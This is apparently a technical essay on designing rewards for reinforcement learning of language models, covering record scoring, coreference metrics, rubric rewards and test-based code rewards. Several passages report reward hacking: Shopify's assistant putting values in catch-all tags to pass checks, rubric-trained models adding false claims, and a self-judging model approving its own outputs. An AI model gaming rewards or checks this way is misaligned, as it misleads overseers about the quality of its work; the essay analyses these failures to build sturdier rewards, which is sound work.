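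GRPO can make a proper score improper because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two outputs give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time on releases of this kind, and state confidences of 60% and 80%. With RLCR's reward, they earn 0.84 and 0.96 if the answer is right, and −0.36 and −0.64 if it is wrong. After subtracting the group's mean, the 80% output gains 0.06 if the answer is right and loses 0.14 if it is wrong, for an average of −0.02, so training correctly moves towards 60%. After also dividing by the standard deviation, it gains 1 or loses 1, for an average of +0.20, so training moves towards the overconfident report. The division makes the Brier score behave something like the absolute-error penalty. Damani and colleagues left it out because they thought this might help with extremely miscalibrated examples, and anyone who trains with a scored confidence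 should probably do the same.

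## Combining scores in nested records

A real record contains several fields and lists, sometimes nested, but the training algorithm needs a single number. The rule for combining the separate scores determines which failures a model can make up for elsewhere in the record.

### Sums, products, minimums and gates

Suppose a record has three parts (location, type of operation and casualties), each with a score between 0 and 1. The table shows four ways to combine the scores. The gate in the last column gives the average if the casualties score is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

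| Location, type, casualties | Average | Product | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An average, or any other weighted sum, lets a model offset a loss in one part with a gain in another at a fixed rate. Under an average, a model that never works out the casualties can still earn two thirds of the reward. This is fine if the other two parts are useful without the casualties.

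A product rises most when the weakest part improves. In the second record, raising the casualties score from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.09 to the product, while raising the type score from 0.9 to 1.0 adds only 0.02. Either change adds 0.03 to the average. But if any part scores zero, the product stays at zero however much the others improve, so it fails the test that correcting an error should raise the reward. Products also shrink quickly as parts are added. Ten parts at 0.5 each give about 0.001.

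The minimum depends only on the weakest part, so if two parts tie for weakest, the model has to improve both before its reward rises. When every part scores either 0 or 1, the minimum and the product both equal an all-or-nothing reward.

With a gate, success elsewhere can't make up for failing the condition. A gate suits conditions that the model already meets fairly often and that the record is useless without, such as readable JSON. It suits the casualties in this example less well, because a model that improves from 0.2 to 0.4 gets no reward for the improvement.

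Many rewards mix these methods. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* gives an example that weights procedural checks at 30% and a language model's judgment at 70%. A record that passes every check but contains nothing useful would then earn 0.30, whereas it would earn 0 if the checks were a gate.

### What to divide by

A score for a record with a variable set of fields also needs a denominator. The next table uses a reference with five fields. The last column shows F1 over field-value pairs.

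| Output | Correct / reference fields | Correct / reported fields | Correct / fields in either | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five fields, three right | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Three fields, all right | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| One field, right | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Five fields, three right, plus five invented fields | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

As with lists, dividing by the number of fields in the reference doesn't penalize invented fields, and dividing by the number reported doesn't penalize omissions. Dividing by the number of fields that appear in either record penalizes both, but it gives a blank and a wrong value the same score, so the model should always guess. F1 counts a wrong value twice, as a surplus pair and as a missed one, so a blank scores higher than a wrong value.

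The press-release program divides by the number of fields that the task requests, so an invented field can't raise the reward, but it isn't penalized either. If the set of fields is fixed, the program can reject any record that contains other fields. The program also treats a missing field as null. If the reference stores null for a fact that the release doesn't state, an empty record earns credit for that field.

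Nested records need a denominator at each level. *Agents-K1* (Cao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to extract structured knowledge from scientific papers. For deeply nested records, its scoring program flattens each top-level branch into pairs of path and value, such as "location/province" and "Helmand", and computes F1 within the branch. It then averages over only the top-level branches in the reference, so an invented value inside one of those branches lowers its precision, but an entire invented branch does not lower the score.

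Averaging over branches stops a large branch from dominating the reward, as intended, but it also gives small branches a lot of weight for their size. If the reference has one value under "location" and twenty under "events", a model that gets the location right and reports no events earns 0.50, although its F1 over all 21 values is 0.09. Weighting each branch by the square root of its size is a compromise that would give this record 0.18.

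### Credit for good form

Designers disagree about how much a record should earn just for being well-formed. *Extract-0* gives zero for invalid JSON or a missing required field, and otherwise averages each field's similarity to the reference. Cao and colleagues add together 0.1 for a marked reasoning section, 0.1 for a marked answer section, 0.1 if the answer parses as a JSON object (0.05 if it is another kind of valid JSON), and 0.7 times F1 for the contents. They wanted a signal the model could easily learn from early in training.

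The table applies both rules to a record with five required fields, each holding one value. It assumes that wrong values earn nothing and that every output has the two marked sections.

| Output | *Extract-0* | *Agents-K1* |
|---|---|---|
| All values right, but unreadable JSON | 0 | 0.20 |
| Readable, with every value wrong | 0 | 0.30 |
| Readable, with no fields | 0 | 0.30 |
| Three values right, two wrong | 0.60 | 0.72 |
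| Four values right, one field missing | 0 | 0.92 |

The zero for a wrong record under *Extract-0* is probably too low in practice. The program compares text by the similarity of sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It applies a minimum similarity of 0.35 to items in lists, but the paper describes no such threshold for single text fields. Two province names are related in meaning, so a wrong one may well get some credit. If wrong values averaged 0.3, a record with nothing right would score 0.30 here too.

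The last row shows that the strict gate can reward a model for inventing a value. A model that knows four values and omits the fifth earns 0, but it earns at least 0.80 if it invents the fifth. A designer who wants the model to leave unknown values blank has to accept an explicit null in a required field.

The 0.30 for form is less generous than it looks. When every output in a group is well formed, they all receive the same 0.30, which cancels out under GRPO. It affects training only when some outputs lack the form. In such a group, however, the reasoning markers alone are worth as much as 0.14 of F1, even with nothing between them. (Group scaling can make format credit matter more than its size suggests, as the section on training explains.)

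A strict gate works better when the model can already pass it. Before training, only 42.7% of the outputs from *Extract-0*'s base model were valid JSON. Supervised training raised this to 79.9%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 89.0%. On 1,000 held-out tasks, reinforcement learning increased the average reward from 0.507 to 0.573. Since invalid outputs score zero, the average among valid outputs rose only from about 0.63 to 0.64. Most of the improvement therefore came from producing valid outputs more often, although the newly valid ones may come from harder documents, which would hide some improvement in their contents. A designer can also avoid invalid outputs by constraining generation to valid JSON.

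### A higher reward with fewer exact answers

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* measured what a smaller payment for form does. The experimenters trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Besides exact match and word F1, they tested word F1 with a floor:

$$r = \begin{cases} F_1 & \text{if } F_1 > 0 \\ 0.1 & \text{if } F_1 = 0 \text{ and the output is well formed} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

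They ran each version with three random seeds. The training figures below are the highest values from the runs with one of those seeds. The held-out figures average all three seeds and seven question sets, using the best checkpoint from the first 180 steps. The untrained model scored 0.092 on the same questions.

| Reward | Training reward | Exact matches in training | Held-out exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
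| F1 with the 0.1 floor | 0.358 | 20.5% | 0.307 |
| F1 | 0.314 | 21.9% | 0.305 |
| Exact match | 0.216 | 21.6% | 0.271 |

The floor produced the highest training reward and the lowest rate of exact matches. At the first measurement, all three models had similar accuracy (4.5% to 4.8%), but their average rewards were already 0.113, 0.072 and 0.045. The gap of 0.041 between the two F1 rewards suggests that about 40% of the outputs were well formed but completely wrong, and earned 0.1 each. Comparing these runs by training reward would therefore wrongly suggest that the floor had improved accuracy.

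However, the floor did not make the trained model worse. On held-out questions, it beat plain F1 by 0.9 percentage points with two of the seeds and trailed by 1.0 with the third. When each run continued to its own limit, plain F1 averaged 0.318 and the floor 0.315, and the best single run (0.352) used plain F1. Differences this small could easily be chance, especially since the experimenters chose the best checkpoints using the same questions on which they report scores.

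The floor may have taught the models to finish their attempts. On questions that need several searches, models trained with it left 5.0% of attempts unfinished, compared with 12.7% for plain F1 and 22.8% for exact match. But among completed attempts with two searches, their answers were the least accurate, at 0.341.

The floor also produces an odd ranking because it replaces F1 instead of adding to it. An answer that lists all 34 Afghan provinces has an F1 of 0.06, so it scores lower than a single wrong province, which gets 0.1. This usefully discourages long lists here, but a long honest answer that shares one or two words with the reference would be penalized in the same way.

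### Facts that are right only together

Some parts of a record mean little on their own. Suppose a release reports two people killed in Marja and five in Sangin, and the model swaps the numbers. A program that scores the districts and the numbers as separate lists gives full marks, even though both districts have the wrong death count.

Cao and colleagues avoid this by scoring relations as triples. A triple such as (killed in, two insurgents, Marja) earns credit only if the relation and both items it links match the reference, so the swapped record earns nothing for its contents. If each triple instead earned credit for the fraction of its parts that were correct, the swapped record would score 0.67, and a model could earn most of the reward without learning which number belongs to which district.

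Strict triple scoring can penalize one mistake many times. If the model misnames a district that appears in four relations, it loses credit for all four. This may be right for a database, where all four entries would be wrong, but it gives a weak model little to learn from.

Adjali, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *EAGER*, combined strict and lenient scores to train a model that extracts events. Each event has a trigger (the word that signals it, such as "detained"), a type, and arguments that fill roles such as attacker or place. The main reward averages six F1 scores. Two are for finding and classifying triggers, two are for finding arguments and giving them the right role, and two score the arguments again but also require each one to belong to the right trigger. On PHEE, a set of medical case reports about drug side effects, the trained model scored 60.5 for roles without this requirement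 and 44.7 with it. Without the two stricter scores, the reward could not have penalized otherwise correct arguments attached to the wrong trigger.

### Trees

The path-and-value method is strict about labels in the middle of a tree. If the model calls a branch "losses" instead of "casualties", it gets no credit for the three correct numbers underneath. That makes sense for a fixed record format, because other software would look for those numbers under "casualties" and not find them. It makes less sense for a document outline or a sentence's grammatical structure, where a label is only one decision among many.

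Tree edit distance is the smallest number of steps that turn one tree into another. Each step inserts, deletes or renames one node, and when a node disappears its children move up to its parent. The wrong branch name would count as a single step. To turn the distance *d* between trees with *m* and *n* nodes into a score, a program can use

$$1 - \frac{d}{m + n}$$

Under this version, a model that copies the shape of the reference tree but gets every label wrong still scores 0.50, because the program needs *n* renames and 1 − *n*/2*n* = 0.50. When most trees in the data have similar shapes, a model could earn about half the reward without reading the input.

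Counting a rename as two steps, a deletion and an insertion, closes this loophole. The score then becomes 2*M*/(*m* + *n*), where *M* is the largest number of nodes that the program can match to nodes with the same label while preserving their arrangement. This is F1 over matched nodes, and the tree with only wrong labels scores 0.

Fast algorithms for tree edit distance depend on the order of each node's children. The fields of a JSON object have no meaningful order, so the program should sort them by name before computing the distance. Algorithms that ignore order are generally impractical for large trees.

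### Clusters and the MUC measure

Records about people or organisations often require the model to group phrases that refer to the same one, such as "a Taliban leader", "the insurgent" and "he". Linguists call this task coreference resolution and each phrase a mention. One of its oldest measures, MUC, gives a very high score to a model that puts every mention into one group.

MUC counts links. Joining five mentions into one cluster takes four links. Moosavi and Strube (2016), in *Which Coreference Evaluation Metric Do You Trust?*, give its recall as

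$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_k \left(|k| - |p(k)|\right)}{\sum_k \left(|k| - 1\right)}$$

where *k* is a cluster in the reference, |*k*| is its number of mentions, and |*p*(*k*)| is the number of pieces into which the model's output splits it. Precision uses the same formula with the two answers swapped.

*On Coreference Resolution Performance Metrics* (Luo, 2005) uses an example with twelve mentions in clusters of five, two and five, which contain 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 links. If the model puts all twelve mentions in one cluster, it splits none of the true clusters, so recall is 9/9. That single cluster has 11 links, so precision is 9/11, or 0.82, and F1 is 0.90.

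A more careful model might never confuse two people but split each cluster of five into groups of three and two. It would find seven of the nine links and add no wrong ones, for an F1 of 2 × 7/(7 + 9) = 0.875, lower than the score for merging everything. The table compares these answers under MUC and four other measures.

| Answer | MUC | B-cubed | CEAF (mentions) | CEAF (clusters) | LEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
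| Both fives split into three and two | 0.875 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| Everything in one cluster | 0.900 | 0.545 | 0.417 | 0.294 | 0.483 |
| Every mention alone | undefined | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.178 | 0 |

B-cubed computes precision and recall for each mention's cluster and averages them. Luo's CEAF matches clusters one to one, as a list scorer matches items. Moosavi and Strube's LEA counts every pair of mentions within a cluster and gives larger clusters more weight. All three rank the careful answer first.

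MUC has the same problem on real data. When Moosavi and Strube merged all the mentions in a standard test set into one cluster, they got a MUC score of 87.91, while the best system at the time scored 72.60. Merging *N* mentions that belong to *m* clusters gives a precision of (*N* − *m*)/(*N* − 1), so the strategy works best when a text mentions a few people many times.

Some of the alternatives reward other mistakes. When Moosavi and Strube added wrong links between mentions that the best system had left out, the system's B-cubed score rose from 60.5 to 64.6. B-cubed therefore breaks the rule that adding a wrong item should never raise the reward. LEA avoids this because it gives credit only for correct links. It still gives 0.483 for merging everything in Luo's example, so a designer who trains on it should check how merging everything scores compared with the untrained model.

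### Separate terms for invention, surplus and omission

F1 combines several kinds of error in one number. Adjali and colleagues wanted to control them separately, so they added these terms to their main reward:

- Groundedness is the share of reported triggers and arguments that appear word for word in the source, averaged over the two kinds. It penalizes invention.
- The surplus term is 1 minus the number of events and arguments beyond the reference's totals, divided by those totals, with a minimum of 0.
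- Coverage compares the number of reported events and arguments with the number in the reference, and can't exceed 1. It penalizes omission.

None of these three terms measures whether an answer is correct. A model that copies random words from the source but reports the right number of events and arguments gets full marks on all three, while its F1 is zero. An empty answer gets full marks on the surplus term and zero on the other two. The terms are therefore only safe alongside the F1 reward.

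Another term gives partial credit for arguments whose boundaries are slightly too wide. Taken literally, the paper's description sets this term to zero when no argument is too wide, so an output with an extra word could earn more from this term than an exact one. The F1 scores would still be higher for the exact output.

The program scales each term separately within a group of outputs, then adds the terms together. This saves the designer from choosing weights and stops the term with the largest variation from dominating. The table shows the average F1 on seven sets of texts.

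| Training reward | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| F1 and valid format | 27.36 |
| + groundedness | 28.73 |
| + surplus | 28.78 |
| + coverage | 28.45 |
| + boundaries | 28.99 |
| All six terms | 30.79 |

Each term seems to help, but about two thirds of the full reward's gain comes from one set of news texts, M2E2, where the score rose from 30.2 to 46.1. On two of the other sets, the score fell slightly. The results also depend on a change to the training method, in which each output in a group is generated with a different selection of irrelevant event types. Without this change, the six-term reward averaged 22.54, below the simple reward's 23.56. On M2E2, the simple reward scored 43.5 without the change, so its 30.2 with the change may be an unusually weak baseline.

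Compared with the simple reward, every version reduced surplus arguments, by between 2,086 and 3,917, but increased missing ones. Groundedness alone added 2,422 missing arguments, probably because a model can raise the share of supported phrases by reporting only the safest. With all the terms together, the increase was 956, perhaps because coverage limited it.

### A valid value in the wrong field

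Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems*, based on a 2025 conference talk, describes how the company trained its assistant, Sidekick, using a reward with several gates. A program first checked that Sidekick's output had valid syntax and followed the required format, and then language models judged whether it did what the merchant had asked.

The model still found ways around the reward, such as searching customer tags for the word "enabled". Shopify says the model used tags as a "catch-all" in place of the proper fields. Tags can contain any text, so the search passed the format checks, and the judges evidently accepted it often enough for it to earn reward. The model also invented identifiers and used values that a field didn't allow, which a complete format check should have caught.

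Shopify updated the format checks and the judges to recognise these failures. The accuracy of the checks rose from about 93% to 99%, and the judges' average correlation, presumably with human ratings, rose from 0.66 to 0.75. After the fixes, complete conversations were as good as those from the model produced by supervised training. The account reports no further improvement, so the fixes may mostly have undone the harm from gaming.

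Press-release records would have the same weakness if they included a free-text "notes" field and a language model judged the record as a whole. The model being trained could put every fact in the notes, where no format check applies. Comparing each field with its own reference value prevents this, because "Helmand" in the notes earns no credit for the province field. Without a reference, the program can reject a free-text value that belongs in one of the specific fields, or the designer can remove the notes field during training.

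### Checklists are sums too

For long answers, designers often replace the fields of a record with a rubric, and a language model marks each point as met or not met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual reward:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k| (1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here *g*ₖ is 1 if the judge finds that point *k* applies to the answer, and *w*ₖ is its weight, which is negative for faults. An answer earns credit for every fault it avoids. If a rubric has seven desired points and three faults of equal weight, a blank answer earns 0.30, the same as a well-formed but wrong record in *Agents-K1*. (In the data that Mahmoud and colleagues used, all the weights were positive.)

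Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a much more accurate one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models from different companies then checked the results. With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the reward based on the three stronger models' judgments levelled off. On the medical questions, these models unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited points early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

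A stronger judge did not solve the larger problem. The three models compared medical answers from before and after training with the strong judge. They preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The table shows how the ratings without the rubric, which were on a scale from 1 to 7, changed.

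| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The rubrics probably explain this. In a sample of 12,956 rubric points, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a type of formatting, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. After training, answers met 42.5% of the inclusion points, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the points for correctness or omission, down from 51.6%. Answers also became longer and contained more false claims. Under a weighted sum, a false claim lowers the score only if a rubric point covers it, and the model can make up the loss by including another required fact.

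Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once and did not test whether rubrics with more weight on errors would prevent the decline. Three language models made the overall judgments and may share biases, though all three agreed on the direction of the changes. Better judging did help, since the decline was much smaller with the strong judge than with the weak one.

In about a third of the cases where judges wrongly gave credit, the point required two things and the judge accepted one. If neither requirement is useful alone, the program should ask the judge about each separately and multiply the answers, so the model gets credit only for meeting both. Splitting the point into two would add the scores instead, and the model would get half the credit for meeting one requirement.

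*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) works out when averaging checklist scores gives a better training signal than a single judgment of the whole answer. It takes full success, the product of all the item scores, as the true target. The average is always at least as high as this product, and the difference is the credit that an incomplete answer gets. But averaging several judgments also reduces the effect of the judge's random mistakes.

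For an answer that fails, they prove that averaging *K* judgments gives a more accurate update if

$$\left(1 - q' + (p' + q' - 1)\,\Delta\right)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le 1 - q$$

Here *p*′ is the rate at which the judge accepts points that the answer meets, *q*′ is the rate at which it rejects points that the answer misses, Δ is the gap, and *q* is the rate at which a single overall judgment rejects failed answers. With a checklist of five points and a judge that is right 90% of the time on each, the left side is about 0.12 for an answer that misses four points, so averaging is better when the overall judgment wrongly accepts at least 12% of such answers. For an answer that misses only one point, the threshold is 60%, so averaging is much harder to justify for near misses. The proof assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, and it does not count the benefit of having some signal when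 no answer in a group is perfect.

Dash and colleagues trained models to follow instructions with several requirements, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. Ordinary code can check these requirements, so the final test didn't depend on a judge. Training on checklist rewards raised the score by up to 11.1 points. The checklists came from the instructions, so they covered most of what the test measured, whereas the medical rubrics left out much of what makes an answer good.

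The same experiments show why the judge should be separate from the model being trained. When one model did both jobs without safeguards, it learned to approve almost everything it wrote, so its measured reward rose while its test score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400.

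## Scoring code by the tests it passes

A scoring program can compare a record with its reference answer field by field. Code needs a different approach because two correct programs may have no lines in common. The scorer runs the code on a set of inputs and compares each output with the expected one. Each input and its expected output form a test.

The number of tests a program passes can be a poor guide to how much work it still needs, because tests are not parts of a program in the way that fields are parts of a record. Correcting one field adds exactly one match, but correcting one line of code may make every failed test pass, and correcting one of two bugs may not make any of them pass.

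### Four ways to score test results

- All-or-nothing is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
- The share passed, or pass rate, is the number of tests passed divided by the number of tests.
- A weighted share counts hard tests for more. If *s*ₖ is 1 when test *k* passes and 0 when it fails, and *w*ₖ is the test's weight, the reward is Σ*w*ₖ*s*ₖ / Σ*w*ₖ.
- Stages give credit for milestones that come before any test passes, such as valid syntax, running without an error and printing something.

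The table applies these rules to a problem with six tests on small inputs and four on large ones. The weighted rule counts each large test as three small ones. The last column uses the stages from *SecureCodeRL*.

| Program | All-or-nothing | Share | Weighted | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isn't valid code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prints a constant that is never right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Right method, small bug (passes 1 small test, 2 large) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
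| Slow method (passes all 6 small tests, no large) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The unweighted share of tests passed ranks the slow program above the nearly correct one. The weights reverse that order, but only because the bug in this example doesn't affect some of the large inputs.

The two simplest rules are to reward a program only if it passes every test and to reward it by the share of tests it passes. Developers use both. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a 501-billion-parameter model on contest problems with the all-or-nothing rule. A program that failed any test, crashed or ran out of time earned nothing. Reflection also removed problems whose statements promised partial marks, since the reward would have contradicted them. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) uses the share of tests passed, on the grounds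 that it gives "smoother gradients" than a binary reward.

Some designers reward the share of tests passed but modify it to favour complete solutions. For programs in the language Q, *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a bonus of 2 if a program passes all of its tests (at most five). A program that passes four of five tests earns 0.8, and one that passes all five earns 3. Suppose four sampled programs pass 100%, 80%, 80% and 40% of the tests. Under GRPO, the two 80% programs each get an advantage of +0.23 without the bonus and −0.44 with it. The bonus stops training from reinforcing partial solutions when the group also contains a complete one. It has no effect when none of the sampled programs passes every test, which is when partial credit matters most.

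*RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a "squared-incentive" reward, which squares the share of tests a program passes. A share of 0.84 becomes 0.71 and a share of 0.30 becomes 0.09, so middling programs lose more than nearly complete ones. But squaring never changes the order of two programs, so it can't correct a wrong ranking.

### Credit before any test passes

*SecureCodeRL* sets the reward at 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running, and 0.6 for printing output. A program that prints the same constant for every input therefore earns 0.6 before it passes any test, and passing *k* of *T* tests adds only 0.4*k*/*T*.

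The complete reward is 0.6 times the staged score plus 0.4 times a security score from Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for risky constructs. A program that only prints a constant contains nothing risky, so its score rises from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76. In the paper's evaluation, every output got the full security score, including the many that weren't valid Python, so even text that could not run would have earned 0.4.

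The stages came from a count of how programs fail. About 60% of failures were wrong outputs, 25% were programs that printed nothing, 8% ran out of time, and the rest crashed or ran out of memory. Credit for printing gives programs that print nothing a way to raise their score, but it doesn't distinguish among wrong outputs. A program with one misplaced label can fail every test and earn no more than the constant.

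High credit for the early stages can also make an honest attempt earn less on average than printing a constant. Suppose 30% of a model's honest attempts crash and earn 0.2, while the rest pass 30% of the tests and earn 0.72. The attempts average 0.56, while printing a constant earns a certain 0.60. The attempts that run would need to pass more than 43% of the tests for honest attempts to average more than the constant. If the reward were simply the share of tests passed, the same attempts would average 0.21, and the constant would earn credit only for tests it passed by luck.

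*SecureCodeRL* gives little evidence on whether the stages work. The experiment trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters and tested each version on 20 problems:

| Version | Valid syntax | Passed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 45% | 0% |
| PPO, simple | 15% | 0% |
| PPO, fresh start | 25% | 0% |
| PPO, continued from the simple version | 60% | 5% |

The 5% is one problem on which the program passed at least one test. The gain in valid syntax over supervised training is three problems, and the other two PPO versions did worse than supervised training. The paper calls this a pilot and leaves the comparison between staged and all-or-nothing rewards to future work. Its reported average rewards, between 0.40 and 0.41, are also too low for the staged reward, which would average at least 0.47 with full security scores and 60% valid syntax. The averages probably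 use the share of tests passed, so they can't show whether the staged reward rose.

A designer who needs stages can make them much smaller. If the milestones earned 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 and the tests earned the remaining 0.94, the honest attempts above would average 0.25 and the constant would earn 0.06. In groups where no program passes a test, GRPO would compute the same advantages as before, because every reward shrinks by the same factor. The constant would still score highest in groups where every honest attempt crashes, so stages make most sense for a model that often fails to produce running code.

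It is better to make credit for security depend on passing the tests than to add it to the test score. In their survey, Masud and colleagues recommend test results as the main reward for code generation and suggest rewarding secondary qualities only when the code passes the tests. They cite Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only if the resulting code works. If security were rewarded the same way, the constant would get no credit for being harmless.

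### Testing the pass rate against all-or-nothing

Li and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of the two simplest rewards. They trained three models on 3,521 Python problems from programming contests and practice sites and tested them on another 403. They used the same settings for each reward, and every run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 sampled programs per problem.

They also used two training algorithms, GRPO and RLOO (reinforce leave-one-out). RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other outputs in the group from each output's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved with a single program and with at least one of 16 programs.

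| Model and algorithm | One try, all-or-nothing | One try, share | 16 tries, all-or-nothing | 16 tries, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

On a single try, the rewards were about equal except with Qwen3-4B, where all-or-nothing was 2.2 points ahead. With 16 tries, all-or-nothing was ahead in every row, by around two points. That lead is small enough that chance could explain it in any one row. In the first row, 15 test problems were solvable only after all-or-nothing training, and 8 only after training on the share of tests passed. But the results don't support the idea that training on the share produces a better final model.

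Rewarding the share of tests passed did speed up early learning in the first setting. The speedup was much weaker under RLOO, and Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation explains the difference. Suppose one program in a group of sixteen passes a single test out of twenty and the other fifteen pass none. GRPO gives that program an advantage of +3.9, the same as a lone perfect solution would get. RLOO gives it 0.05, compared with 1 for a perfect solution.

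They tried two refinements in the first setting. Weighting the tests by difficulty gave 40.4% on one try and 55.3% on sixteen. Rewarding the share of tests passed for 256 steps and then switching to all-or-nothing gave 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as all-or-nothing throughout. A designer who wants the faster start can therefore probably begin with partial credit without hurting the final results, as long as training later switches to all-or-nothing.

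### Why more signal did not help

Among groups whose rewards differed at all, 77.5% contained three or more different values, and 47.2% of the programs in those groups had a reward strictly between 0 and 1. Lack of variety in the rewards was therefore not the problem.

Li and colleagues then examined what the model learned from partial credit. They took an early checkpoint and 392 problems on which none of the 16 sampled programs passed every test, so the model would have learned nothing from an all-or-nothing reward. For each problem, they applied one small update based on the share of tests passed and measured the change in the probability of a known correct program. On the whole, the probability barely rose. It rose noticeably when they added a different version of the correct program to the group. Some individual samples pushed the model towards the correct program and others pushed it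 away, so the effects tended to cancel.

This measurement is narrow because it follows only one correct program per problem over one step. An update could make some other correct solution more likely, or help only after many steps. However, the measurement does fit the final results.

To find out why the updates conflicted, the researchers had a language model compare each failed program with the correct one. It separated programs that needed only a small fix from those with a fundamental fault, such as the wrong algorithm, a trick that worked on only some tests, or a method that was far too slow. Both kinds appeared on 318 of the 392 problems. On 116 of those (36%), the best fundamentally wrong program passed more tests than the best nearly right one.

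On 225 of the 392 problems (57%), GRPO would have reinforced at least one program with a fundamental fault while discouraging at least one near miss. That figure depends heavily on how the judge separates the two, and ranged from 22% to 57% with other instructions and a second judge. On 36% of problems, the best flawed program passed more tests than the best near miss. This result was steadier, ranging from 29% to 37%, and it held up when the judge could not see how many tests each program had passed. On the other 64%, the best near miss did at least as well, so the share of tests passed contains some information about closeness to a solution, but it is too unreliable to train on without something to correct it.

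In one example, the task was to replace every number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One program multiplied the whole grid into a single enormous integer and divided it by each number in turn. It passed 84% of the tests but ran out of time on the large grids. Another program was closer to the efficient solution, but a logical error made it pass fewer tests, so it got a lower advantage. Training on those rewards moves the model towards the first method, which can never pass the remaining 16%.

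Li and colleagues call the first program fundamentally wrong, although its method gives correct answers and fails only on speed. Someone who needs to process small grids would prefer it to the buggy one. Whether partial credit failed here depends on whether the designer wants programs that are useful now or programs that resemble the final solution, and test results can't measure that resemblance.

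The comparison has other limits. Li and colleagues did not tune the settings separately for each reward, and all the problems were short Python tasks. By the end of training, their main model could solve about three quarters of its training problems within 16 tries, so there were plenty of correct solutions for an all-or-nothing reward to reinforce. For a model that almost never succeeds, rewarding the share of tests passed might be useful for a while despite its faults.

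### How programming contests group their tests

Contest organisers met this problem two decades earlier. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, each task is worth 100 points, and organisers used to divide these among individual tests. Forišek (2006), in *On the Suitability of Programming Tasks for Automated Evaluation*, went through the tasks from three years of the contest looking for incorrect methods that were easy to write and scored well:

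| Task | Incorrect method | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis (2004) | Try rectangles until time runs out, then print the best so far | 80 |
| Farmer (2004) | Take the largest pieces first, and flip a coin in doubtful cases | over 90 |
| Hermes (2004) | Make the locally best move at all but one step | 45 |
| Rectangle (2005) | Always make the two piles equal | 70 |

On Artemis, several contestants submitted a correct algorithm that was slightly too slow and got about 40 points, half of what the guesswork got. The causes varied by problem. Half of the tests for Hermes were too small to catch anything. No good tests were possible for Farmer, because the coin flip earns at least 50 points on average whatever the inputs are.

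The Polish Olympiad in Informatics used a different rule, which the IOI borrowed for several tasks in 2005. The organisers divide the tests into groups, and a program earns a group's points only if it passes every test in the group. They can put small, tricky inputs in the same group as large random ones, so a program has to handle both.

Suppose a task has yes-or-no answers and 100 tests, half with the answer "yes". A program that always prints "yes" passes 50 of them and earns 0.50 under the plain share. If the designer sorts the tests into ten groups of ten, each containing both answers, and gives credit for a group only when the program passes all ten tests, the same program earns nothing. A program that guesses at random also averages 0.50 under the plain share, but only about 0.001 with grouped tests, because its chance of passing a group is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

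Grouping still allows partial credit. A program that passes each test with 90% probability, independently of the others, passes a group of ten about 35% of the time. Under an all-or-nothing rule, it would pass all 100 tests less than once in 30,000 attempts. Real test results are not independent, since a program usually fails similar inputs for the same reason, but the grouped reward still falls between per-test credit and the all-or-nothing rule.

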